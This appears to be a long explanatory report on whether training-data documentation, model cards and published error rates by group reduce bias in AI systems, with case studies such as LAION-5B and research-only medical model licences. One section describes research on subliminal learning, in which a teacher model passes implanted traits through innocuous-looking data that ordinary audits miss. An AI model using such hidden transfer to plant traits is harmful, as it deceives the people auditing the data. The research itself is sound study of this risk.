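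Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed issues more often and at an earlier stage of the session. The study doesn't compare times in minutes because it was often hard to tell exactly when an engineer had noticed an issue. For example, some engineers called face recognition "scary" long before they voiced a clear objection.

The result is also less certain than it looks from the percentages (64% against 33%). Even if the datasheet had made no difference and the same 11 engineers would have spoken up anyway, random assignment would have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The difference was even smaller for unrepresentative training data, the issue that matters most here. Five of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised it unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one.

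Problems were easier than usual to notice in both groups. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were prominent in the news. The datasheet also described the people in the data more openly than most of the statements that large developers publish. Asking people directly worked almost as well as giving them the datasheet, since 11 of the 12 people who had said nothing while working named an issue once the interview began. A manager who regularly asked about bias might get much of the benefit without a datasheet.

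People without technical training are less likely to notice bias in training data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three experiments by Chen, Jang and Sundar, in which 769 people saw prototypes of a system for recognising facial expressions. In one version, most of the happy faces in the training data were white and most of the sad faces were Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants saw no bias in such data. They usually suspected bias only when the system performed worse on Black faces. Black participants were more likely to notice the skew, mainly when the sad faces were Black.

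These participants saw sample images but no written account of the imbalance. A statement that 90% of the sad faces were Black might have worked better. But this kind of disclosure can also reassure people too much. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that people expected more fairness and had more trust when they saw signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled it. The surgeon classifier D in the first section had balanced data and still recognised fewer women, so a reader who relied on such a sign would have been wrong to trust it.

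### Does noticing change what teams do?

Boyd could not compare how well the two groups acted on what they had noticed, because few engineers reached a decision in the 25 minutes. In the interviews, four engineers, all with a datasheet, considered replacing the photographs with another dataset. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

Most of the other ideas involved changing the mix of people in the photographs, but the engineers disagreed about the right mix. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers or the US population, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one suggested matching the criminal population. Two considered digitally darkening pictures of light-skinned people, although one of them changed their mind after realising that facial features differ too. These plans could lead to very different systems, and nobody built or tested any of them.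 The datasheet therefore at most helped the engineers notice a problem in the data, without establishing which remedy would reduce errors.

*What's documented in AI?* includes the only experiment among these studies that measured behaviour on a public platform. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no model card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes of work. For comparison, the researchers took 92 similar models and left their documentation alone. They counted weekly downloads for three weeks before and three weeks after the change and divided each model's figures by its earlier average, so that very popular models wouldn't dominate. The estimated effect is a difference in differences:

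$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

*T* is the average for the models with new cards, and *C* is the average for the comparison models. Subtracting the change in *C* removes any rise or fall that affected all the models equally. The employee uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022.

| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change in comparison models |
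|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The first batch showed no effect, and the second showed a large one. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were looking for models. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after each upload, so it doesn't explain the difference well. With so few models, chance is at least as plausible an explanation. A detailed card may attract users, but this experiment can't establish the size of the effect.

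More downloads can mean more harm. If the 29% figure were right, a flawed model that 100 teams would have used would attract 129. To keep the number of harmful systems at 100, more than a fifth of those teams (29 of 129) would have to avoid harmful uses because of the card. Download counts can't show whether that happened, or whether anyone read the section on limitations or came for the example code.

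Newer research doesn't settle whether documenting the data reduces harm. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined which features go with popularity on Hugging Face. In the cards of popular models, the features that mattered most were those that help people understand a model, try it out, trace related work and cite it. Of 18 popular cards examined more closely, 12 also discussed intended uses, limitations or risks. The study is correlational, so popular models may simply have developers with more time to write.

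*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) did run an experiment, comparing a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a long report. Participants given the card worked faster and better on tasks such as writing emails. Developers rated the card's usability at 67 out of 100, against 59 for the report, although some participants wanted the report's detail. Shorter documents may therefore help readers understand a risk, but the study did not test which model people chose or how that model performed for different groups. None of these studies shows that documentation led a team to a less biased model.

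A better test is possible. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each build a system to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness of bias and technical knowledge, then measured the bias in 8.2 million predictions. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. A third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to incentives.

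This supports the last step in the chain, because it shows that engineers who get better data build less biased systems. The experiment did not include datasheets, so it did not test whether a document would lead engineers to seek out such data. Researchers could test this with the same design by giving half the engineers a datasheet, letting them all choose between datasets, and comparing the errors of the finished systems by group.

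### What happens when error rates by group become public?

Experiments by Yahia and colleagues suggest that readers can't work out from a list of data sources how a model will treat people. Publishing the model's error rates by group removes the need to infer this, and there is some evidence that companies respond to such disclosures.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. They tested it on portraits of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. They sent each company the results in December 2017 and named all three publicly in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

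| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4% |

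All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results, and IBM did so in 66 days. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women at each company, though they remained higher than for any other group. Overall accuracy also improved, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making the software worse for everyone else. In August 2018, the two unnamed companies still had error rates for darker-skinned women similar to those of the named companies 15 months earlier.

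The comparison can't show that the audit caused the whole difference. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in May 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved over the same period. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police forces used its software and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit, so the two companies aren't a random sample. The named companies may already have had improvements under way. They had no access to the test photographs, which makes it less likely that they tuned their software to that test. The error rates leave out faces that the software failed to detect.

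The audit also differed from a transparency statement because outsiders published it. They tested several competitors on the same photographs, named them and attracted press coverage. A developer that chose its own test and published its own results by group might feel much less pressure. Still, the change in errors on people's faces is closer to a measure of harm than anything in the datasheet studies. But guessing politicians' gender does not directly affect them, and the retest did not examine what happened to people whose employers or local police used the software.

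### What do other kinds of disclosure achieve?

Food labels have a much longer record than datasheets. In 2019 Siyi Shangguan and colleagues combined the results of 60 studies of labels on packaging, menus and displays. Labelling reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%. Manufacturers reduced the artificial trans fat in their products by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%, though these two figures rest on only a few studies. If they are right, labels can help even shoppers who never read them, because manufacturers change the food.

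Documentation could work in a similar way if preparing a statement led developers to change their data or models. There are small signs of this. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool that reminds data scientists to fill in a model card, including its ethics sections, while they build the model. Among 16 participants, those using the tool thought more deliberately about the model's context and ethical concerns. Some of Heger and colleagues' interviewees also said that the datasheet questions had made them think critically about their data. Neither study measured whether the resulting models treated groups more equally.

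The comparison with food labels is weak when a transparency statement makes only a vague promise of broad coverage. A food label lists the grams of trans fat, so a manufacturer that removes them can show customers a lower number than its rival, but a vague promise gives a developer no number to improve. A table of error rates by group would be much more like a food label.

Disclosure can also make behaviour worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people saw a jar of coins briefly and estimated its value, with a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it more closely. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested $20.16 if they didn't have to reveal this, and $24.16 if they did. The estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough,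 and they earned less than when the adviser's incentive stayed secret.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel that having given a warning permits them to be biased. Similarly, a developer that has warned of possible bias might feel less obliged to remove it. This is only a conjecture, since developers have different incentives from advisers and a model card contains no advice to exaggerate. But the study does show that a truthful disclosure can do harm.

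In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued against mandatory disclosure in general. They said that lawmakers like it because it looks helpful and costs the government little, but that it relies on people reading, understanding and using far more information than they have time for. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen later tracked about 48,000 households' visits to online software sellers. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement.

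That figure is a poor guide to how many hospitals would read a model card. A team rarely chooses an encoder, may have a legal duty to check it, and can pay a specialist to do so. Ten of Boyd's 11 engineers read their datasheet, though they knew a researcher was watching. The argument applies more strongly to patients and job applicants, who rarely choose the model and could do little with a list of its data sources.

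Restaurant hygiene grades come closer to the missing test of whether disclosure reduces harm, because researchers could compare them with illness. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their grades in 1998. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that this had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and the result became a standard argument for disclosure. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the result with better data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in Southern California before the requirement began. Admissions then fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Researchers can't do the same check on the *Gender Shades* follow-up, because it has no earlier figures for the companies that the audit left out.

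## Why can an accurate statement leave the bias in place?

A statement about training data is more like a list of ingredients than a hygiene grade, which gives diners the result of an inspection. Readers have to work out for themselves how the data will affect the model. Even if a developer published a complete and truthful statement, with none of the vague phrases in OpenAI's summary, a patient or a job applicant might be no better off.

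### Nobody can calculate the behaviour from the data

Biderman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a developer who wants an image generator's pictures of a given profession to show women as often as women hold that job in official US statistics. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to the official share doesn't achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method does.

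A skew in the data can grow or shrink at every later stage. Suppose 30% of a dataset's pictures of lawyers show women, and its transparency statement includes that figure. If filtering, pretraining and post-training each multiply the odds that a picture of a lawyer shows a woman by between 0.7 and 1.3, the finished generator could show women in 13% to 48% of its pictures of lawyers, and the published figure would still be correct for the dataset.

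The order of the data matters too, because examples that come late in training influence a model more than early ones. Two developers could therefore publish identical lists of training data and release different models. Developers also change a system's behaviour without any training, and even a perfect account of the training data would not include those changes. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men when users asked for a "CEO", and OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

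In experiments by Yahia and colleagues, no data recipe removed the bias, which supports the same conclusion. But they could run those experiments only because the developers of OLMo and Pythia had published their data and intermediate checkpoints. If researchers ever learn to forecast bias, they will need more disclosures of that kind. Some decisions need no forecast, such as whether a children's hospital should test a model trained only on data from adults.

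### Traits that readers cannot see in the data

Even if a developer published every line of a dataset, readers might miss some of what a model would learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same starting model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal.

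In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the original Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose cats in 2.9% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored cats chose them in 91.1%.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's score for "cat" equals a weight *a*, and its score for the number 7 equals *a* + *b*. If the instruction to love cats works like raising *a* by 1, the teacher will also write 7 more often. To match the teacher, the student's training has to raise *a* + *b* by 1. It raises each weight by 0.5 because both affect the score equally, so the student's score for "cat" rises half as much as the teacher's. If the student's score for 7 depended on *b* and *c* instead, training on the same numbers would leave its score for "cat" unchanged.

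Cloud and colleagues made a more general argument of this kind. Let *δ* be the change in weights that separates the teacher from the shared starting model, and let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. For a small *δ*, a training step of size *η* that reduces the squared error moves the student's weights by *Δ* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, so

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

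The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested how much the shared start matters. They gave small Pythia and OLMo models a preference for an animal, then trained student models on numbers these teachers produced. Control students learned from an unmodified model's numbers. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control student did. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal.

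| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

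Even the 14% in the last row is well above chance, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting model, though it is much weaker without one. The exact percentages depend on the range of training settings that Tang and colleagues tried.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artifact of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model's original weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's question. In one case, a student model gave wolves as its answer 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training and 13% of the time with no system prompt. The original model did so about 9% of the time.

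Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that limiting how freely fine-tuning can change a model made transfer stronger, whether the limit came from LoRA, a penalty on large changes or a larger set of examples. With 25,800 number sequences, about 3% of a fully fine-tuned student's answers named cats, compared with 87% under the most restrictive form of LoRA. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning too, so the effect no longer looks like an artifact of LoRA.

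Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that stereotypes about religion, race, gender and class can also pass to a model through text that mentions none of the groups. Traits can pass even through text that contradicts them. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that favoured a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it.

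These experiments used teacher models with deliberately implanted traits and student models trained on one teacher's output. They don't show how much bias passes from teacher to student when a developer mixes generated text with trillions of words from other sources.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that ordinary audits of the data would miss such a signal. They found that the weight changes produced by training on some of these data align with the trait implanted in the teacher. This might lead to a better audit, although an auditor would presumably need some idea of which trait to look for. A simpler safeguard is for developers to name the models that generated the data, as they are already asked to do in the EU template, and to name the model that training started from. Readers would then know which teacher to test and whether it shares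 a starting point with the student, which would be a reason for more concern.

### Sources without reasons

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that a list shows what a dataset contains but not why. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language pages from institutions. A developer could list every website it crawled without revealing how the crawler's rules shaped that list.

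Orr also argues that documentation turns a messy series of decisions into a tidy story after the fact, which hides the points where someone could have objected. On this view, a more detailed list won't add much accountability.

The objection matters most to people who want to change a dataset. If a developer explains that a blocklist like the one Stranisci and colleagues tested is meant to remove pornography, critics can propose a filter that also does this but flags fewer mentions of transgender people. A hospital choosing between two finished encoders needs the error rates more than the developer's reasons.

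Some templates already have a place for reasons. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, put a "curation rationale" at the start of the section on how a dataset was made. But a stated reason can't replace access to the material. The datasheet for *LAION-5B*, a huge public collection of links to web images, gives the minimum CLIP similarity score between a picture and its caption, 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest. Nobody could tell from those numbers which people the filter removed. Hong and colleagues could measure a similar filter's effect on men and women because they had the unfiltered images.

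### Statements that get lost on the way

Several other teams may work on a model between its original developer and the person affected. One team might fine-tune the model, another merge its weights with those of a second model, and a third distil the result by training a smaller model to imitate it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the model card is often the only document that accompanies a fine-tuned model. If each team had an 80% chance of naming the model it started from, a user of the third team's model could trace it back to the original only about half the time.

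Real records are patchier. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face had a label naming a base model, and only 7.1% had one naming a training dataset. Those figures overstate the gap somewhat, since a model trained from scratch has no base model and some developers describe their data in the text of the card. The study also checked a smaller collection of linked datasets, models and apps for a README, the file that normally holds the documentation. Apps, the products closest to the public, lacked one most often, at 67%, compared with 18% of models.

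In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) had experts check the evidence for the origins of 200 compact or derived language models. The experts could identify the model family in 158 cases but a single definite parent in only 56. Knowing the family may not be enough, because two versions from the same developer can have different training data.

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build software with them. Only about 28% of the publishers and 31% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Only around 5% to 7% of the people invited took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most.

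A link back to the original statement would solve part of this, and hosting sites could require one. But a link wouldn't help where the derived model behaves differently, because the statement describes the original model. *BiasIG* (2026) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with three faster versions distilled from it, and all three scored markedly worse on social bias. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) also found that distillation can make a model rely more on spurious correlations, and that using a larger teacher model doesn't prevent this.

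### People who have no choice

McMillan-Major and colleagues distinguish the people who use a model from the people it affects, who may have no control over its use. Patients and job applicants are usually in the second group and can rarely choose another system.

People whose pictures end up in training data have little more control. The LAION-5B datasheet states that nobody notified them and that they may not have agreed to the original upload. It points to a search tool, but few people would think to search a dataset they have never heard of. Anyone who does find a picture of themselves can ask the website hosting it to delete it, or ask LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, to remove the link.

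Organisations can search a dataset on behalf of the people in it. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal children's private information. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every link that matched. The children didn't have to read the datasheet, but Human Rights Watch needed a searchable index.

### Warnings that excuse a known harm

McMillan-Major and colleagues wrote in 2021 that authors could misuse documentation templates like theirs to justify work that causes known harms, by documenting the harms without trying to address them.

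The unusually frank LAION-5B datasheet says that the data contain racist and abusive material, and links between gender and jobs. It warns that a model trained on the data could reinforce stereotypes, and that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the dataset as it stands. Yet LAION released the index under a licence that permits commercial use, and one of the dataset's sponsors, Stability AI, went on to back the image generator Stable Diffusion.

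Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of the dataset's English-language portion. They had filtered these parts for qualities such as image size and estimated attractiveness, and could therefore say they hadn't used the dataset as it stood. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* repeats the warnings. It restricts the model to research, describes it as unfit for products without further safeguards, and states that "white and western cultures" are often the default in the model's pictures. Both documents told users about the bias, but the model still produced biased pictures.

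If a transparency statement frankly warns that a model has learned stereotypes, a company that puts the model into a product can't later claim that nobody told it about them. But this evidence helps the people affected only if a regulator, a court or a large customer acts on it.

### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B consists of 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. LAION selected the images from more than 50 billion in Common Crawl and began distributing the dataset in 2022. Because the index was public, researchers could check what LAION had admitted only in general terms in the datasheet.

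Birhane and Prabhu (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared the 2-billion-link English portion with an earlier collection of 400 million. According to *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), the audit sampled 12.8 million captions from the larger set and 3.2 million from the smaller one, and used software to flag hateful, targeted or aggressive language. The rate was nearly 12% higher in the larger set. Some harmful captions also got past a filter that judged only the images. The software will have misread some captions, but others can check the result by taking another sample.

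In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the training images included child sexual abuse material. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). The researchers did not view the abusive images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

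Thiel identified 1,008 links, or about one in every 5.8 million. Someone who opened 100,000 links at random would have had less than a 2% chance of finding one. A summary of sources or a small sample would almost certainly have missed them.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before the report's official publication date. LAION had tried to filter out such material from the start, and 404 Media found public chats in which its leaders had discussed the possibility that some would get through. In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it compared its index with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. Many of the other removed links were probably already dead.

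Outsiders couldn't run the same check on the training data for OpenAI's CLIP or DALL-E, because OpenAI hasn't released that data. LAION argues that openness is safer for this reason. The case supports that argument, but it also shows why a company might prefer secrecy, since releasing the dataset exposed LAION to a scandal that a company with a closed dataset could avoid even if its data had the same problem.

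The cleaning did not change models that developers had already trained. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel recommended that hosting sites stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards. The company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face only in late August 2024, more than eight months later. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling this a planned retirement of old code. That November, a Partnership on AI (2024) case study found that offenders still favoured models derived from version 1.5. It's uncertain how far the abusive training images are to blame. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says that they probably influenced the models but may not have changed the output drastically.

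Other users have re-uploaded version 1.5 to Hugging Face. One copy includes the original model card with its warnings. Another repository, whose name suggests it is also a copy, had an empty model card and 33,004 downloads in a month.

The case is stronger evidence for audits of illegal content than for audits of bias. LAION could delete 2,236 links because child-protection organisations had lists to match them against. A stereotype about chief executives comes from millions of ordinary pictures, so deleting a list of links would not remove it.

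### What a statement needs in order to support a decision

A hospital choosing an X-ray tool needs to know how often the tool misses disease in patients like its own. The table shows invented results by group for a tool that detects collapsed lungs. The tool wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in each group.

| Group | Ill patients tested | Missed | Share missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
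| Men | 500 | 45 | 9% | 7% to 12% |
| Women | 400 | 56 | 14% | 11% to 18% |
| Black patients of either sex | 40 | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |

The gap between men and women is probably real, so the hospital can ask for a better tool or arrange a second reading of women's X-rays. The figure for Black patients is too uncertain to rely on. A hospital that treats many of them would have to run its own test first.

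The statement must also describe the tested population. Suppose these patients were all adults at two American hospitals, and none had a chest drain. The results would not show how well the model works for children, and they could fail to reveal that it relies on drains.

Finally, the statement needs to give the conditions under which the figures hold, including the decision threshold, the type of scanner and the exact version of the model. For a language model, they include the system prompt, since the preference for wolves in Nief and colleagues' student model appeared under one prompt and almost disappeared under another. The figures also apply only to one trained copy. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out that repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random start can produce a much worse model, and it proposes that developers report how often this happens. A team that fine-tunes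 or distils the X-ray tool would therefore have to test the resulting model and publish a new table. If that table showed a gap, the list of data sources would help the team look for the cause.

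## Why are so many pretrained models limited to academic use?

A developer that has no reliable error rates by group can release its model for research and forbid anyone to use it on patients. Such limits are common among encoders for tissue images but rare among pretrained models in general. Many of these limits have little to do with bias. Developers also restrict models to comply with a dataset's terms, to protect patients' privacy or to keep the commercial rights.

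### How common is the limit?

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, sorted the licences of 605,367 models on Hugging Face in April 2025. Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues (2025), in *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare*, examined 45 models, of which 40 are medical and five are general models that medical teams build on. The current version of their survey covers models up to September 2026.

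| Models | Number | Non-commercial licence | Open-source or similarly permissive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Hugging Face, with a recorded licence | 605,367 | 3.1% | 62.8% |
| Used in healthcare | 45 | 8 (18%) | 16 (36%) |
| Pathology encoders among these | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The 3.1% is probably too low. Jewitt and colleagues could not classify the licences of another 13.5% of the models, and 19% had licences written specially for AI models. Some of these AI-specific licences allow only research, as *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) points out. Many models have no licence at all. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found no licence for over a third of the items it studied, and by default copyright law gives nobody else, including academics, permission to copy them. None of these counts treats face-recognition models separately.

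The medical count is based on a closer look at each model, but it covers few models, and Alkaeed and colleagues included only those with a paper or model card they could cite. Restriction to research use is clearest among pathology encoders, which process images of tissue slides. Even the fifth encoder, Prov-GigaPath, has a download form that requires research use, although its licence is open-source. Medical language models are less restricted: *MeditronFO* (2026) lists nine with downloadable weights and classes only two as research-only or proprietary.

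In radiology, the more common obstacle is that researchers don't release their models. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* found that only 13 of 113 deep-learning studies had released their models.

### When the training data set the terms

Some developers limit their models to academic use because they believe their training data require it. NVIDIA trained NV-Embed-v2, a text encoder, partly on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset meant for non-commercial research. An NVIDIA representative said on a public forum that the company therefore couldn't declare the model commercial, according to *The Commercial Tax* (2026). The restriction comes from Microsoft's rights in its dataset and is unrelated to how the model treats different people.

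Hospital data come with stricter terms. To use MIMIC, a collection of patient records from a Boston hospital, researchers must prove their identity, take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement. MIMIC's guidelines also treat any model derived from the records as sensitive, and say it should be shared only on PhysioNet, the repository that hosts MIMIC, under the same agreement as the original data. A model trained on EHRSHOT, another set of health records, has similar conditions on Hugging Face, where users must supply a certificate from the training course.

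Face recognition has the same problem with photographs from the web, since those who collect them usually neither own the copyright nor have the consent of the people pictured. The code for InsightFace, a popular set of face-recognition tools, is open source, but its training data and the models trained on that data are licensed only for non-commercial research.

These terms can pass through several models. One bowel tissue classifier on Hugging Face has the same non-commercial licence as the encoder UNI because its makers trained it on UNI's representations, even though the classifier contains neither those representations nor UNI's weights.

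### Private data inside the model

A model trained on patient records might reveal information about the patients. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues tested this by inserting invented names into MIMIC notes, training versions of BERT on them, and trying to recover the names and the patients' illnesses. Simple methods failed, but the researchers warned that more sophisticated ones might work. The models' weights are available only to approved users, through PhysioNet's *Clinical BERT Models Trained on Pseudo Re-identified MIMIC-III Notes* (2021).

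Privacy is more closely related to bias than the dataset terms are. Yang and colleagues found that a classifier can work out a patient's sex or race from CheXzero's representations. Such representations disclose information about the patient, which a diagnostic tool could also use as a shortcut. An academic-use licence doesn't remove that information but only limits who can look for it, though the people it allows may include the researchers best placed to test whether the shortcut matters.

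### Liability and commercial rights

Developers also use licences to divide their market. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) records that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights have an open-source licence, while the version with 3 billion is for non-commercial use. Bias is unlikely to explain why only the smallest of these four is restricted. The company Paige released its first Virchow pathology encoder under an open-source licence and then put the stronger Virchow2 under a non-commercial one. Neither case proves a motive, but business strategy explains both more easily than safety does.

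Paid versions are better evidence of why these limits exist. The French company Bioptimus offers its pathology encoder H-Optimus-1 free to academics and sells commercial access through its own platform. Paying removes the ban on commercial use but not the ban on clinical use, which covers diagnosis, treatment and the development of medical devices. The two limits therefore serve different purposes, even though academic users accept both at once.

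Bioptimus also disclaims liability for losses and decisions that result from using its models. If a tool built on an encoder misses more disease in women, a disclaimer like this helps to place legal liability on whoever built the tool, which gives the encoder's developer less reason to look for the bias.

### When nobody has validated the model

Lack of testing is the reason most closely connected to bias. *OpenMidnight* (2026) describes a pathology encoder with openly released weights. It calls the encoder "a research model, not a validated diagnostic system" and warns that uneven performance across patient populations, hospitals and imaging conditions could cause harm.

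A developer can warn users about a model's limits without a restrictive licence. *Nanopath* (2026) has an open-source licence that permits commercial use, and warns separately that nobody has validated its models for clinical decisions and that they may perpetuate biases from particular groups of patients. QuPath, a free program for analysing tissue slides, also has an open-source licence but isn't intended for diagnosis, as *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) notes.

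More representative data don't necessarily remove the limit either. An international group is building Global RETFound, an encoder for images of the retina, from data meant to represent patients around the world. According to Moorfields' *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model*, the group will test it on several diseases and then release it for non-commercial research. This suggests that underrepresentation isn't the only reason for such limits.

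### What particular releases allow

The terms of five well-known models differ on who may use the models and for what purposes. The information for CLIP comes from its model card, which is advice rather than a licence.

| Model | Academic research | Commercial product | Use on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | Yes, after approval | Only with permission | No |
| H-Optimus-1, free version | Yes, after approval | No | No |
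| CLIP (2021) | Yes | Advised against | Advised against |
| First LLaMA (2023) | Yes, after approval | No | No |
| MedGemma | Yes | Yes | Yes, with official authorisation where the law requires it |

Mahmood Lab, a research group at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, trained UNI on about 100 million images cut from 100,402 tissue slides, most of them from private hospital collections. *Model Card for UNI* limits the model to "non-commercial, academic research purposes". The ban on commercial use also covers models trained on UNI's output and datasets made with UNI. Users must register individually with an institutional email address, explain their research and promise not to pass the model on or try to identify patients. The lab tells companies to contact it.

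The conditions protect privacy and commercial rights in some detail. The card highlights UNI's results on underrepresented types of cancer, but it doesn't break down the patients by age, sex or race, or give error rates by group. We can't tell from the licence whether the lab had found a bias.

UNI's licence, a standard one from Creative Commons, also has a "no derivatives" clause. A hospital may fine-tune the encoder for its own research but may not distribute the result. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that adapting a model to local patients and releasing the new version is a central reason for sharing medical models. The clause can make it harder to correct a bias. If a university in Nigeria reduced UNI's errors on Nigerian patients by fine-tuning it, the university would need permission to give the improved model to the hospital next door.

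OpenAI's January 2021 *Model Card* for CLIP lists every deployed use, "whether commercial or not", as out of scope. It also advises against uses such as image search in a controlled setting, unless the user has tested the model thoroughly with a fixed list of categories.

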